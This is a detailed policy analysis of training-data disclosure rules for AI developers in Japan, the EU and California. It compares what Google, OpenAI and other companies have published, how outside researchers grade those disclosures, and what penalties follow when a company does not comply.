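Google's first reason is true, since a trained model consists of numbers and nobody can look up a web address in them. But Principle 2 concerns the training data, which is separate from the model and may still be on the company's servers. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), an industry group whose members include AI developers, made a similar argument to Google's at the April hearing. It said that developers cannot trace an output back to a single address, because a model learns patterns from billions of pieces of data. Principle 2 does not require companies to trace outputs.

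*独自日本語Webコーパス構築のための巡回クロール基盤構築* (石原, 2026), a presentation about SB Intuitions' own crawler, describes the usual process, in which the program fetches a page, finds the links on it and adds the new addresses to a queue. The company therefore has each page's address when it collects the page. To answer a question about the page years later, it must have kept that address and a record of what happened to the page.

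Many companies apparently do not keep such records. According to the Cabinet Office minutes of 23 April, Furukawa said that a developer who wants a newspaper's articles typically gives the crawler only the front page's address, and the crawler finds the rest. He said that ordinary crawlers do not automatically log every page they download. A company could write a program to log them, but it would have to store a huge number of addresses, link each one to the content found there, and record which pages it later deleted. If it kept no logs of past crawls, it could not recreate them.

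Atsushi Okada, the lawyer on the panel, then asked about domains. Furukawa conceded that, leaving aside other problems such as trade secrets, a company could say whether a domain was on its crawler's starting list. This weakens ABEJA's refusal if ABEJA did its own crawling, because it should have had such a list, but it may never have received one if it used datasets that others had crawled.

Google's position is hard to reconcile with its duties in Europe. A company that can rank its crawled domains for the EU summary must have records of them, so it could check whether the illustrator's domain is included. Some datasets consist of addresses, such as LAION-2B-en, a collection of image links.

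An answer about a domain would still be less reliable than an answer about a page. According to 石原's presentation, Common Crawl takes only a limited number of pages from each domain, so a company that used it might correctly answer yes for a domain without having a copy of the page. Pages also change, and the fox might have been added to its page after the crawler visited. These are good reasons to attach a warning to an answer, but not to refuse to give one.

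Google's second reason is that it has no mechanism, which is close to the excuse that the code rejects. 春夏冬 notes that Google gave technical reasons for this but did not say when it would have one. If Google means that it cannot reliably answer questions about individual pages, that may count as technical impossibility, but it has not explained why it could not answer questions about domains.

The trade-secret reason is weak for a single request, because a competitor would learn very little from knowing that Google had crawled one illustrator's website. Thousands of requests could reveal much more, but the code already lets companies cap the number. Google also lets website owners keep their content out of training through a control called Google-Extended. This may protect the illustrator's future drawings, but it gives her no evidence about the fox.

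### The wider dispute over individual requests

Furukawa objected that Principle 2 goes further than Japan's existing rules on evidence. He asked why people with copyright claims should get help that people with other claims, such as those for physical injury, do not. He also pointed out that rights holders around the world were already suing AI companies without such disclosures.

Japan's book and magazine publishers replied that the lack of lawsuits in Japan did not show there was no problem, because many rights holders give up when they see the cost of a case. Commercial broadcasters said that rights holders need to know whether their content was in the training data before they decide whether to sue. Their argument is better than Furukawa's on this point. An illustrator with a single drawing of a fox usually cannot afford to start a case without knowing exactly what a model learned from,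 as the large companies that have sued in America can.

Furukawa also worried about having to decide who owns a copyright, since many start-ups have no trained lawyer. The legal scholar Yoshiyuki Tamura asked whether a company could simply turn away people who obviously weren't the owners. Furukawa thought a conscientious company would still want evidence, because accepting one person's claim to a work means rejecting someone else's. But a company can say it crawled example.com without deciding who owns the drawings there, and answering the wrong person will usually do little harm.

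Tamura and the electronics industry association JEITA both noted that Japanese courts already infer copying when two works are very similar. JEITA concluded that Principles 2 and 3 were unnecessary. Tamura agreed about Principle 3, but he thought Principle 2 might be useful because evidence of access to the original could greatly strengthen the inference. It would help most where the resemblance is noticeable but not overwhelming, as it might be between two cartoon foxes.

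The most serious objection is that companies have no reason to help someone who is about to sue them. The Japan Intellectual Property Association made this point in April, and the code's reference to litigation strategy practically amounts to a concession. At the August meeting, the secretariat replied that the AI company will not always be the defendant, and that some companies abroad had disclosed information in lawsuits without a formal discovery process. Principle 2 therefore seems most likely to work in disputes like the one over the mug, where the company can answer without admitting wrongdoing.

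Rights holders had the opposite complaint, that the principles cover too little. The newspaper publishers and the Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), an anti-piracy group for Japanese publishers and studios, wanted to ask about particular content as well as addresses. CODA argued that an address should serve only to identify a work, and that the company should then check whether its data contains any video with that work in it.

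CODA's proposal would matter a great deal to an animation studio. The studio may never have posted a film on its own website, while other people have uploaded hundreds of clips to video platforms. If the studio asked only about its own domain, an AI company could truthfully answer "no" even if its model had learned from all the clips. To find the clips, the company would have to search the content of its data, including clips that someone had cropped or edited, which is far more work than looking up an address. The government kept the narrower question about web addresses.

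It also kept the limit to information that companies can easily check. The record industry federation IFPI wanted to delete this limit, along with fees and caps. Without the limit, a company might have to search petabytes of old data to answer one request. The drawback is that each company decides what it can easily check.

### Other ways to find out

**Japan.** Opponents of Principle 2 argued that existing legal procedures were enough. The code mentions two. One, under Article 163 of the Code of Civil Procedure, lets the parties to a lawsuit put written questions to each other, but the law does not punish a party that fails to answer. If the illustrator had sued only the shop owner, she could not use this procedure to question the AI company.

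She could also ask the court under Article 221 to order the company to produce documents. If a party to the case disobeys such an order, the court may accept the other side's account of what the documents contain. A company that is not a party can be fined up to ¥200,000, a very small amount for Google. The court may also excuse a company from producing technical secrets.

Before suing, a lawyer can send questions to the future opponent or ask the bar association to send an inquiry to a third party. Neither carries a direct penalty for silence, so both have much the same weakness as Principle 2.

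**The European Union.** The AI Act gives rights holders no right to ask about a particular work. The nearest equivalent to Principle 2 is the European Commission's recommendation that providers answer requests about domains missing from the public summary. Rights holders don't have to be preparing for a lawsuit to ask, but providers can refuse without explaining why.

Companies that signed the copyright chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must also name a contact for rights holders and deal with substantiated complaints that they have broken their commitments, for example by ignoring robots.txt. A publisher whose server logs show a company's crawler on a blocked page can use this procedure. It is less useful to an illustrator who suspects her work is in the training data but has no evidence, because the company does not have to tell her what the data contains.

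A 2004 EU directive on enforcing intellectual property rights lets courts order a company to produce evidence. The claimant must first present whatever evidence is reasonably available to support the claim, which is difficult for someone who needs the company's records to show that any copying took place. The court must also protect confidential information.

In a pending case, the Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over its chatbot Gemini, and a Hungarian court referred questions, including some about training, to the EU's Court of Justice. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the Court of Justice on 3 November that the training questions were hypothetical and inadmissible, partly because "nothing supports the assumption" that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He accepted that the chatbot had presumably used the articles to answer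 users' questions. This difference is understandable because a publisher can see a chatbot's answers but not its training data. The opinion does not bind the Court of Justice.

The European Parliament's proposed presumption of use would help claimants in this position.

**California.** AB 2013 does not require companies to answer questions or even name a contact. AB 412, which would have let copyright owners ask about their registered works, failed in August 2026. Rights holders depend mainly on discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence the other requests, within reasonable limits.

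Discovery is much more powerful than Principle 2. A company cannot refuse merely because it does not want to help its opponent, and a judge can punish it for disobeying an order. But the rights holder must sue first, with enough facts to make the claim plausible, and owners of American works normally have to register them before suing. Judges also restrict who may inspect training data, so the illustrator's lawyers and experts might see it while she could not.

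She might be able to use American discovery without suing in America. Section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code lets people involved in foreign proceedings ask a US court to order a company in its district to provide evidence, even if the proceedings are only within reasonable contemplation. Judges can refuse requests that are too broad or burdensome, and she would need an American lawyer. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have their headquarters in California, so a Japanese publisher with enough money may get further this way than under Japan's own code.

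Under the TRAIN Act, a bill Senator Peter Welch introduced in the US Congress in 2025, a copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained a model on her work could subpoena the relevant records without first filing a lawsuit. If the developer did not comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. Under Principle 2, by contrast, a company that cannot or will not answer only has to explain why.

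## What companies have published and how to judge it

Five businesses filed under Japan's code on the first day, 26 October 2026: ABEJA, Google, Truth-Science, By My Side Labs and SB Intuitions. 春夏冬 takes these names from the Cabinet Office's public list as of 27 October. The list did not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, xAI, or Japanese developers such as NTT and Preferred Networks.

The list was one day old, so a company missing from it had not necessarily decided against the code. The Cabinet Office had warned that new names could take time to appear, and it was asking ministries and industry groups to encourage companies to file. It also offers to host the disclosure of any company that has difficulty posting one on its own website.

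Google wrote one disclosure for all its public services in Japan and the foundation models (large models that companies build other products on) behind them. It published a list of its crawlers and described Google-Extended, its control for keeping web pages out of training. Covering them all in one document fits poorly with Principle 1, which covers each model's name and version. SB Intuitions was more specific and named its Sarashina3 series.

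ABEJA's published datasets are more useful than any of the government's sample answers because anyone can search them for a particular text. However, ABEJA chose which datasets to release.

### California's documents

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had posted documentation under California's AB 2013 by 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. xAI posted a short statement on 30 December 2025, while suing to stop the law.

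It is less clear what Meta did. AI CERTs, a certification company, lists Meta, Stability, Midjourney and Character.AI among those that published by the deadline. But it also wrongly reports that xAI declined to disclose anything, so its list needs checking. *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, notes that several major developers had still published nothing in early 2026.

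OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is only about 250 words long. It describes all of OpenAI's systems together and names no model, dataset, website or supplier.

OpenAI still touches on nearly all of the statute's twelve topics. It gives approximate dates and a purpose for processing its data, and says plainly that it uses synthetic data. It gives the size only as "trillions of tokens", which could mean 2 trillion or 200 trillion. It says only that its data "may" include copyrighted material, personal information and aggregate consumer information. For copyrighted material, "may" is too weak, since OpenAI crawls the web.

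OpenAI says least about whether it purchased or licensed any of the data. It mentions "data that we partner with third parties to access", which could describe a purchase, a licence or neither.

Anthropic discloses a little more about personal information. According to the wiki article, the company says it picks up this information incidentally when collecting public web pages, and uses technical measures to make it appear less often in answers. Like OpenAI, Anthropic says its data may include copyrighted material.

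The newsletter Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* reports that the detection program Pangram labelled the whole disclosure AI-generated. The PDF's title also still contained the word "DRAFT". Detectors make mistakes, and a disclosure written by AI can be accurate. The word "DRAFT" is a better reason for doubt, because it suggests that nobody checked the file carefully before posting it.

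In *AI Models and Training Data*, QuillBot, which makes a writing assistant, puts its answers under plain questions, such as how it acquired its data and whether the data includes personal information. Readers can spot a missing answer much more easily than in OpenAI's continuous text. However, the law firm Goodwin (2026) treats the OpenAI and Anthropic documents as early signals of how companies will comply. If smaller developers copy OpenAI, California will end up with many short statements that are hard to compare.

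### The EU's summaries

The largest AI companies were slow to publish summaries in Europe. In December 2025, four months after the duty took effect, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's newest models had reached the market without a meaningful summary. OpenAI and Google had given only very brief descriptions of their training data in their model cards.

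When Blankvoort and colleagues searched in January 2026, they found four summaries, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, SpeakLeash and Bria AI. They also found a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which Microsoft had not labelled as a public summary. In March, they wrote in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) that open-source developers were leading in transparency.

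More summaries appeared as the 2 August enforcement date approached. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for the Gemma 4 family, is dated 31 July. AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group behind the January search, had found 39 summaries by 7 August. By early December it had found 80, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*.

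OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and xAI have each published at least one summary. In August, the lab found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, but Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek have since published them too. The December list has nothing from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei or Xiaomi.

The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but don't appear to have one, including 14 from Google, six from Anthropic and four from OpenAI. These findings are preliminary, and some entries may not be violations. For example, the list includes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google names in its summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family. The lab may think the models are too different to share a summary, since it has criticised Google for grouping them so broadly. It also accepts that OpenAI may not need a separate summary for GPT-5.6 Sol if that model is based on GPT-5.6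 Luna, which has one.

Nobody keeps an official register that would settle such questions. Maynard, who compiles the summaries into a dataset, had to trace several through an academic survey and model cards.

The summaries that exist often lack details that rights holders need. In August, the lab found that no company had named the websites it crawled. Most companies that used Common Crawl did not say which of its periodic snapshots they had used, so rights holders could not look up the right one. Mistral had not named its crawler. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, but not when it had collected the rest.

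### The same company under different rules

By late October, Google was the only large American AI company that had published something under all three rules. Its Japanese and European documents differ most in whether Google explains what it leaves out. It gives reasons in the Japanese document for not answering questions about individual web addresses, but gives no reason in the European document for omitting the list of domains.

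The European document is Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family, dated 2 July. The first of these models reached the EU market in November 2025, so the summary came more than seven months late. In the field for the most relevant domains, Google describes "publicly available websites across educational, government, legal, and research sectors". It describes its large public datasets in nearly the same words, without naming any of them.

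The form asks for the date of the latest data acquisition and the crawling period, but Google answers both with a "knowledge cut-off" of January 2025. A knowledge cut-off is usually the date after which a model has little information about the world, and a company can still collect older material, or data for later training, after that date. A publisher that blocked Google-Extended in March 2025 therefore cannot tell whether it acted in time.

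Google's answer on crawlers is similarly hard to use. It links to a list of Google's common crawlers but does not identify which ones collected the training data. It describes the crawlers' purposes as building search indexes, other product-specific crawling, and analysis, and does not mention training AI.

Google discloses some things in Europe that Japan's code doesn't specifically cover, including that it trains on people's chats with Gemini Apps. It also states in its summary that it used the Gemini 3 family to generate synthetic data. The summary covers models in that same family, so a reader who tries to trace the synthetic data to its source may end up back at the same document.

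OpenAI was not on Japan's list in October, but its documents show how much more a company may disclose in Europe than in California. The table compares OpenAI's California statement with its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Subject | European summary | Californian statement |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Astra and its later releases | OpenAI's systems in general |
| Amount | Over 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video | "Trillions of tokens" across all types |
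| Public datasets | Common Crawl by name, others by type | "Publicly available data" |
| Crawler | GPTBot | Not named |
| Start of collection | About March 2013 | About 2018 |
| First use of the data | Not given | 2021 |
| Copyright | No direct answer | "May be protected" |
| Synthetic data | Made with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and other models | Used |

OpenAI publishes the name of its crawler and its use of Common Crawl for Europeans, so it can hardly regard either as secret in California. It chose to make its California statement vague. Californians who want to know about GPT-6 Astra would learn more from the EU summary.

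The two start dates do not match. OpenAI did not exist in March 2013 and introduced GPTBot only in 2023, so the European date cannot be when GPTBot began crawling. It may reflect pages that other organisations collected, or it may be when the pages first appeared online. But the European field covers only crawling by or for the provider, and Common Crawl's archive belongs under public datasets.

The Californian date for first use is also odd, because OpenAI had trained GPT-3 by 2020. It may refer only to first use in systems that AB 2013 covers, which are those released since the start of 2022. Without an explanation of either date, a publisher cannot use them to tell whether OpenAI took its articles in, say, 2016.

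### What the studies measure

The AI Accountability Lab grades EU summaries on transparency, meaning how much information they provide and how clearly, and on usefulness, meaning how well people can find, understand and use it. By early December it had graded 64 of the 80 summaries. These are some of its grades:

| Company or project | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
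| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

A C means a score of 50 to 59 percent, and a D+ means 40 to 49 percent. Only ten summaries got a B+ or better on both measures, and none came from the large companies in the table. Twenty-seven got a D+ or worse for usefulness.

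The grades come from up to 242 questions about each summary. An evaluator gives each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 points and multiplies that score by a weight from 1 to 25. AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* explains that the researchers chose the weights according to how important they thought each piece of information was. They skip questions that don't apply, but count optional fields as required so that companies get credit for filling them in.

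In the January study, one researcher scored each of the five documents and another checked the scores. They recorded no disagreements, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than agreement between two people scoring separately. In their paper, Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall score as the average of the section scores. That average would give Apertus 95 percent for transparency, an A+, but they published 92.9 percent, an A. On its website, the lab describes dividing the total points by the maximum possible, which probably explains the difference.

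A more serious limitation is that the evaluators assume a summary is true unless it contradicts itself. A company could describe the wrong data clearly and completely and still get an A. The evaluators can show that a summary is vague or incomplete, but they would need the company's records to show that it is false.

The scoring also favours companies with simple data. A company that never trained on its users' conversations only has to say so. Four of the five documents in the January study got full marks for transparency about user data. This may partly explain why small developers score so well, but it doesn't excuse the large companies' worst answers, because a company with complicated data can still name its datasets.

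*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025, gives 13 companies a score out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models, including their training data. The researchers used an AI agent to help find information, checked everything it found by hand, and consulted the companies extensively. The average score was 40.69. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78. A middle group that included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15.

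Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that training data remained one of the least transparent areas, as in 2023 and 2024. Among the six companies it tracks across the three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place to fifth and sixth, while AI21 Labs and Anthropic rose to first and second.

A high score on the index does not mean that a company has met its legal duties. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, but the AI Accountability Lab has found no EU summary for any of four IBM models that it thinks need one. The same is true of two models from Writer, another of the top three. Companies earn points on the index for information published in any form, whereas the EU requires a particular document. xAI came near the bottom of the index but has published summaries that the lab considers slightly more useful than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

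The index also came out too early to show what the three rules have achieved, because AB 2013 had not taken effect and none of the big companies had published an EU summary. It works better as a baseline for the next edition. No one seems to have scored California's documents in a comparable way, so opinions about them rest mostly on reading a few of the best-known ones.

### Six questions for judging a disclosure

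Most readers don't have time for 242 questions, but six will usually show whether a disclosure is useful. Companies revise these pages, so it helps to save a dated copy first, as Blankvoort and colleagues did.

1. Has the company answered every item? Compare the document with the EU form, California's twelve topics or the items in Japan's Principle 1, and check that each answer fits its question. In the Phi-4 document, Microsoft's answer about whether it had used public data was that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".
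2. Does the company name the model and its version? A statement about "our systems" may not be true of each one.
3. Does it name its sources or only describe their type? "Common Crawl" is a name that people can look up, while "web data" is a type.
4. Does it give dates and sizes? Check that a date refers to the right event, such as the end of collection, and that a size has a unit.
5. If it withholds something, does it give a reason? The reason should explain why the company cannot disclose that particular item. "Confidential" on its own does not.
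6. Can an outsider check anything? Crawler names, public datasets, announced licensing deals and the same company's disclosures elsewhere are good places to start.

OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra is a good document to test because OpenAI published it on time: it came out on 2 September 2026, the day before the model reached the EU market.

OpenAI fills in every required field or marks it as not applicable, but two important answers don't fit the form. In the field for domain names, it lists kinds of websites, such as "legal and government resources". The European Commission's form offers only "yes" and "no" boxes for the question about commercial licences, but OpenAI added an "Other" box and ticked it. It explains that its partnerships may include access to archives and other non-public content, so the answer is probably yes, at least in part.

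OpenAI names the model clearly but applies the summary to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle" without listing them, so someone using a later version has to work out whether the summary covers it.

OpenAI names few of its sources for GPT-6 Astra. It lists Common Crawl, GPTBot, three of its own models that produced synthetic data, and ChatGPT and Codex as products whose users' conversations it may train on. It does not name any partner, private dataset or crawled website. The answers on user data are easy to misread because OpenAI ticks "no" for conversations with the model itself and then "yes" for its other products, including ChatGPT. Most people would consider the second answer more important because GPT-6 Astra was new.

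The list of public datasets also looks incomplete. OpenAI ticks text, images, video and audio but names only Common Crawl, for text. Under the EU's 3 percent rule, a provider can leave all its public image datasets unnamed only if it used at least 34, because with 33 or fewer, at least one must be above the threshold. The same is true of video and audio. OpenAI may have used 34 or more datasets of each type, with none above the threshold, but it more likely left some names out. Google names no public datasets, so for its list to be complete, it would have to have used at least 34 for every type of data it took from them.

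OpenAI ticks the highest size band for all four types of data. These bands have no upper limit, so they reveal little about such a large model. The dates are more useful, as OpenAI says that crawling ended in May 2026 and that its latest data of any kind dates from 6 August 2026. A newspaper that blocked GPTBot in June 2026 therefore knows it acted too late to keep its pages out of that crawl. One that blocked it in 2024 still cannot tell how many of its articles OpenAI had already taken, because the crawling period covers 13 years.

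OpenAI gives no reason for leaving out the domains or the Common Crawl snapshots, although even Japan's voluntary code calls for companies to explain why they withhold an item.

Outsiders can check a few of OpenAI's statements. Website owners can look for GPTBot in their server logs, check whether the visits came from the internet addresses OpenAI publishes for it, and see whether it kept collecting pages after they blocked it. They can also search Common Crawl for their pages, though without the snapshot dates they cannot tell which copies OpenAI might have used. The US government list of piracy markets that OpenAI mentions is also public, but OpenAI uses it only as "a signal" when filtering websites, so a site's appearance on the list does not prove that OpenAI excluded it. Nobody outside the company can verify the amount of data or how well the filters worked.

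The lab's grades of C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness seem fair. A newspaper can learn which crawler to block and when the crawling for this model ended. An illustrator can learn that OpenAI used more than a billion images, but she isn't told of any dataset, website or supplier where she could look for her own.

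## What follows if a company does not comply

If the developer of Sample-1, the invented chatbot model, publishes nothing about its training data, or posts only the sentence "We trained our model on publicly available data," it breaks no law in Japan. In the EU, the AI Office can fine it. A public prosecutor in California can sue it under a general business statute, but nobody can predict how large the penalty would be.

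| | Japan | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is disclosure compulsory? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who checks it? | Nobody | The AI Office | Public prosecutors, if they choose to |
| Highest penalty | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $2,500 per violation, under a separate law |
| Known action by early December 2026 | None possible | Requests for information | None |

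### Japan: no penalty and no referee

A company that never accepts the code does not have to explain anything and does not appear on the Cabinet Office's list. If a company accepts the code and then posts only one empty sentence, it breaks a public promise but faces few other consequences. The secretariat doesn't review the company's page or answer an illustrator who writes in about it, and the code has no procedure for removing a company from the list.

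If anything, the code is harder on companies that sign up than on those that stay away, because only signatories write explanations, and they can be criticised for poor ones.

A false disclosure is riskier than a missing one. If a company told consumers that it avoided pirate sites while knowingly crawling them, it might break Japan's general law against misleading representations. A cautious lawyer could therefore conclude that it is safer to answer vaguely.

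Japan also has a 2025 statute on AI (called the "AI law" here to distinguish it from the EU's AI Act). According to an overview by 内閣府, businesses must cooperate with government measures, and the government can analyse cases in which someone's rights were infringed and give companies guidance and advice. Officials could perhaps use this to ask Sample-1's developer about its data, but the developer could ignore them without penalty. In an outline described in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026), the government acknowledges that some businesses did not cooperate with an investigation under the AI law. The outline doesn't name the businesses or specify what was investigated, but their refusal is a bad sign for a code that relies entirely on cooperation.

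Two days after the expert panel approved the code, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, complained in *生成ＡＩ規制骨抜き* (roughly "generative AI regulation gutted", 2026) that the code had neither legal force nor penalties and strongly reflected what businesses wanted. Businesses won several late changes, but the government kept Principles 2 and 3 over their objections.

Supporters value the code for other reasons. One respondent to the consultation called disclosure a deterrent. Panel member Koji Okumura made a more modest case in August, according to the minutes of AI時代の知的財産権検討会. He said the field is so new that neither the people requesting information nor the companies providing it know what to expect, and that the code gives both a reference point.

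Okumura's point holds even without penalties, because a publisher can now ask a company why it has not answered a question on a published government list. The deterrence argument needs more support, because a company can write "Conducted" about its web crawling, as in the government's specimen answer, without revealing anything embarrassing. A company that stays off the list doesn't have to write even that.

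### Whether customers will do the enforcing

Japan's AI code has no penalties. The Cabinet Office expects "market principles" to reward companies with good practices. Japan took the same approach in its earlier Stewardship Code, which also has no penalties and was the model for the AI code.

Institutions readily signed up to the Stewardship Code. About 127 had accepted it by the end of May 2014, roughly three months after it came out, and the list later passed 300. One reason is the Government Pension Investment Fund, which manages the reserves of Japan's public pensions and is one of the world's largest investors. It accepted the code early and expects the asset managers it hires to accept it or explain why not, so managers that want its business have a strong reason to accept.

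The code also changed how some investors behaved. A 2017 revision called for investors to publish how they had voted on each item at each company's shareholder meeting. Many large asset managers began to do so, which let outsiders check their stated policies against their actual votes. Several big life insurers at first declined and explained why, as a comply-or-explain code is meant to allow.

It is less clear that the explanations were good. In 2023, nine years after the code began, Japan's Financial Services Agency issued an action programme for corporate governance reform subtitled "From Form to Substance". The subtitle suggests the agency thought companies and investors had not moved beyond box-ticking.

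Britain's stewardship code, on which Japan modelled its own, offers a more direct test. In 2016 Britain's Financial Reporting Council announced that it would grade signatories' statements and publish the results. At first, about 40 of the nearly 300 signatories qualified for the top tier. After the council told signatories what was wrong and gave them time to rewrite their statements, more than 120 did. A government-commissioned review by John Kingman in 2018 still found the code ineffective in practice, and suggested abolishing it if it continued to produce only boilerplate.

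The experience with investors is fairly discouraging for the AI code. Investors signed up in large numbers when a huge client wanted them to, and British investors improved their statements when an official body read them. The AI code has no such client yet, and its secretariat has ruled out reading the disclosures. The Financial Services Agency also supervises many of the investors on its list under other laws, which gives them reasons to stay on good terms with it. AI companies have much less to fear from the Cabinet Office's intellectual property secretariat.

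The government is the most obvious large client that could still press companies to comply. At the August meeting, ABEJA's founder, Yosuke Okada, asked officials to ensure that the code did not become an excessive burden in government tenders or in the stock exchange's reviews of companies that want to list. His worry is understandable, since a start-up could lose a contract over a supposedly voluntary document. But tenders and listing reviews could also make companies more likely to comply. If ministries gave even a few points in a tender to companies with a complete disclosure, a company that sells to the government would have a better reason to write one than the code provides.

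Private buyers have less reason to care about compliance when their supplier covers their copyright risk. Several large AI companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, promise to cover certain business customers' costs if someone sues them for copyright infringement over a model's output. These promises have conditions, but a bank with one may not feel much need to study the supplier's training data. A small studio that uses an open model without such protection has more at stake but less bargaining power.

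### Japan's planned penalties do not cover training data

In November 2026, Japan's government outlined a revision of the AI law that would add penalties, but these would not help enforce the code.

The revision of the AI law is about dangerous capabilities. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) reports that a Cabinet Office working group saw the first draft on 11 November. Providers of AI above a certain capability level would have to take safety measures, and the government could issue orders backed by penalties. A week later, the group's outline limited the new rules to serious disruption from powerful AI, such as its misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or nuclear terrorism. Other problems stay under existing laws and guidelines. The five items for the new law do not include copyright or training data.

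On 27 November, officials presented an outline of the bill itself. According to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), a Jiji Press report, the bill would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, and the government wants to finish it soon and submit it to the Diet, Japan's parliament. The report does not mention training data either.

If the bill passes in this form, OpenAI could face a penalty in Japan for refusing to report on a cyberattack, but not for ignoring the intellectual property code.

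The bill may still matter to rights holders as a model for later legislation. Under the working group's outline, a company would face a penalty only for ignoring a later demand for a report or an order to fix the problem, not for the original failure. The outline also covers foreign services that people in Japan use to a certain extent. A statute on training data could work the same way. Officials who noticed an empty page would tell the company to complete it and seek a penalty only if it refused. This would suit Principle 1 well, because anyone can see whether a page is empty.

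It would suit the individual questions under Principles 2 and 3 less well, and those are the principles the secretariat had in mind when it told the panel in August that legislation might become necessary. A company can decline such questions by explaining that an answer is technically impossible, and an official would need access to its records and some engineering knowledge to check that claim. There is no date for legislation or for revising the code, which provides for revisions "when deemed necessary", depending on how companies respond, how well it works and what other countries do.

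### The EU: from a request to a fine

The duty to publish a summary has applied to new models since August 2025, but the AI Office could not seek fines over it until 2 August 2026. Sample-1's developer released its model in November 2026, so it has no such grace period.

A case could run as follows:

1. The AI Office notices that the summary is missing, or someone tells it. It may begin with an informal "structured dialogue" with the company.
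2. It sends a formal request for documents or information, with a deadline. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can be fined for that alone.
3. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, though this will rarely help to find out what is missing from a summary.
4. It can require the company to take measures to comply, such as publishing the summary. In serious cases it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the EU market.
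5. Before any fine, the Commission sends its preliminary findings and lets the company respond.
6. The Commission decides on the fine. The company can challenge it before the Court of Justice of the EU, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider for intentionally or negligently breaking the duty itself, whereas officials under Japan's outline would have to wait for a company to disobey an order. Negligence would not be hard to show if a company knew about the form and published nothing.

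The maximum EU fine is 3 percent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. 日本時事新聞 gives the same figures from a comparison that officials prepared for the Japanese working group. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with turnover below €500 million.

| | Large provider | Small provider |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide turnover | €20 billion | €4 million |
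| 3% of turnover | €600 million | €120,000 |
| Ceiling | €600 million | €15 million |
| Ceiling as a share of turnover | 3% | 375% |

The ceiling is therefore far harsher for the small company, which could in theory owe almost four years' revenue for a missing form. For most other infringements, Article 99 of the AI Act caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at the lower of the two amounts, which would be €120,000 here. Article 101, which covers general-purpose models, has no such rule.

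In practice, a €15 million fine for the small company is very unlikely. The Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and keep the fine proportionate. A small developer that replies to the first letter and publishes its summary within a few weeks may well pay nothing. But it has to rely on the Commission's judgement, whereas the large provider's fine cannot exceed 3 percent of its turnover.

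A missing or one-sentence summary is an easy case for the AI Office because most of the form's required fields are blank. Long documents that fill in every field but give little information are harder. Google and OpenAI both listed kinds of websites where the form requires domain names. That looks like a breach if the instructions are read literally, but the companies could argue that the Act requires only a "sufficiently detailed summary" and that the form goes further than the law allows. The AI Office would probably have to win that argument in court before every large provider filled in the field properly.

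Timing may also help some companies avoid fines. Google published its summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family late, but still a month before the Commission's power to fine began. The Commission would have trouble fining Google for a delay that had ended by then, though it can still act on whatever is missing from the document now. The situation is different for a model that has needed a summary since 2025 and still has none, because its provider commits a new breach every day.

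The AI Office's first known step was to send information requests on 24 August. By early December it had announced no decision or fine over a training-data summary. That isn't surprising after four months, since Commission investigations of large technology companies often take years. The Dublin researchers who grade the summaries have listed 46 models that seem to lack one, which gives the AI Office possible cases to investigate.

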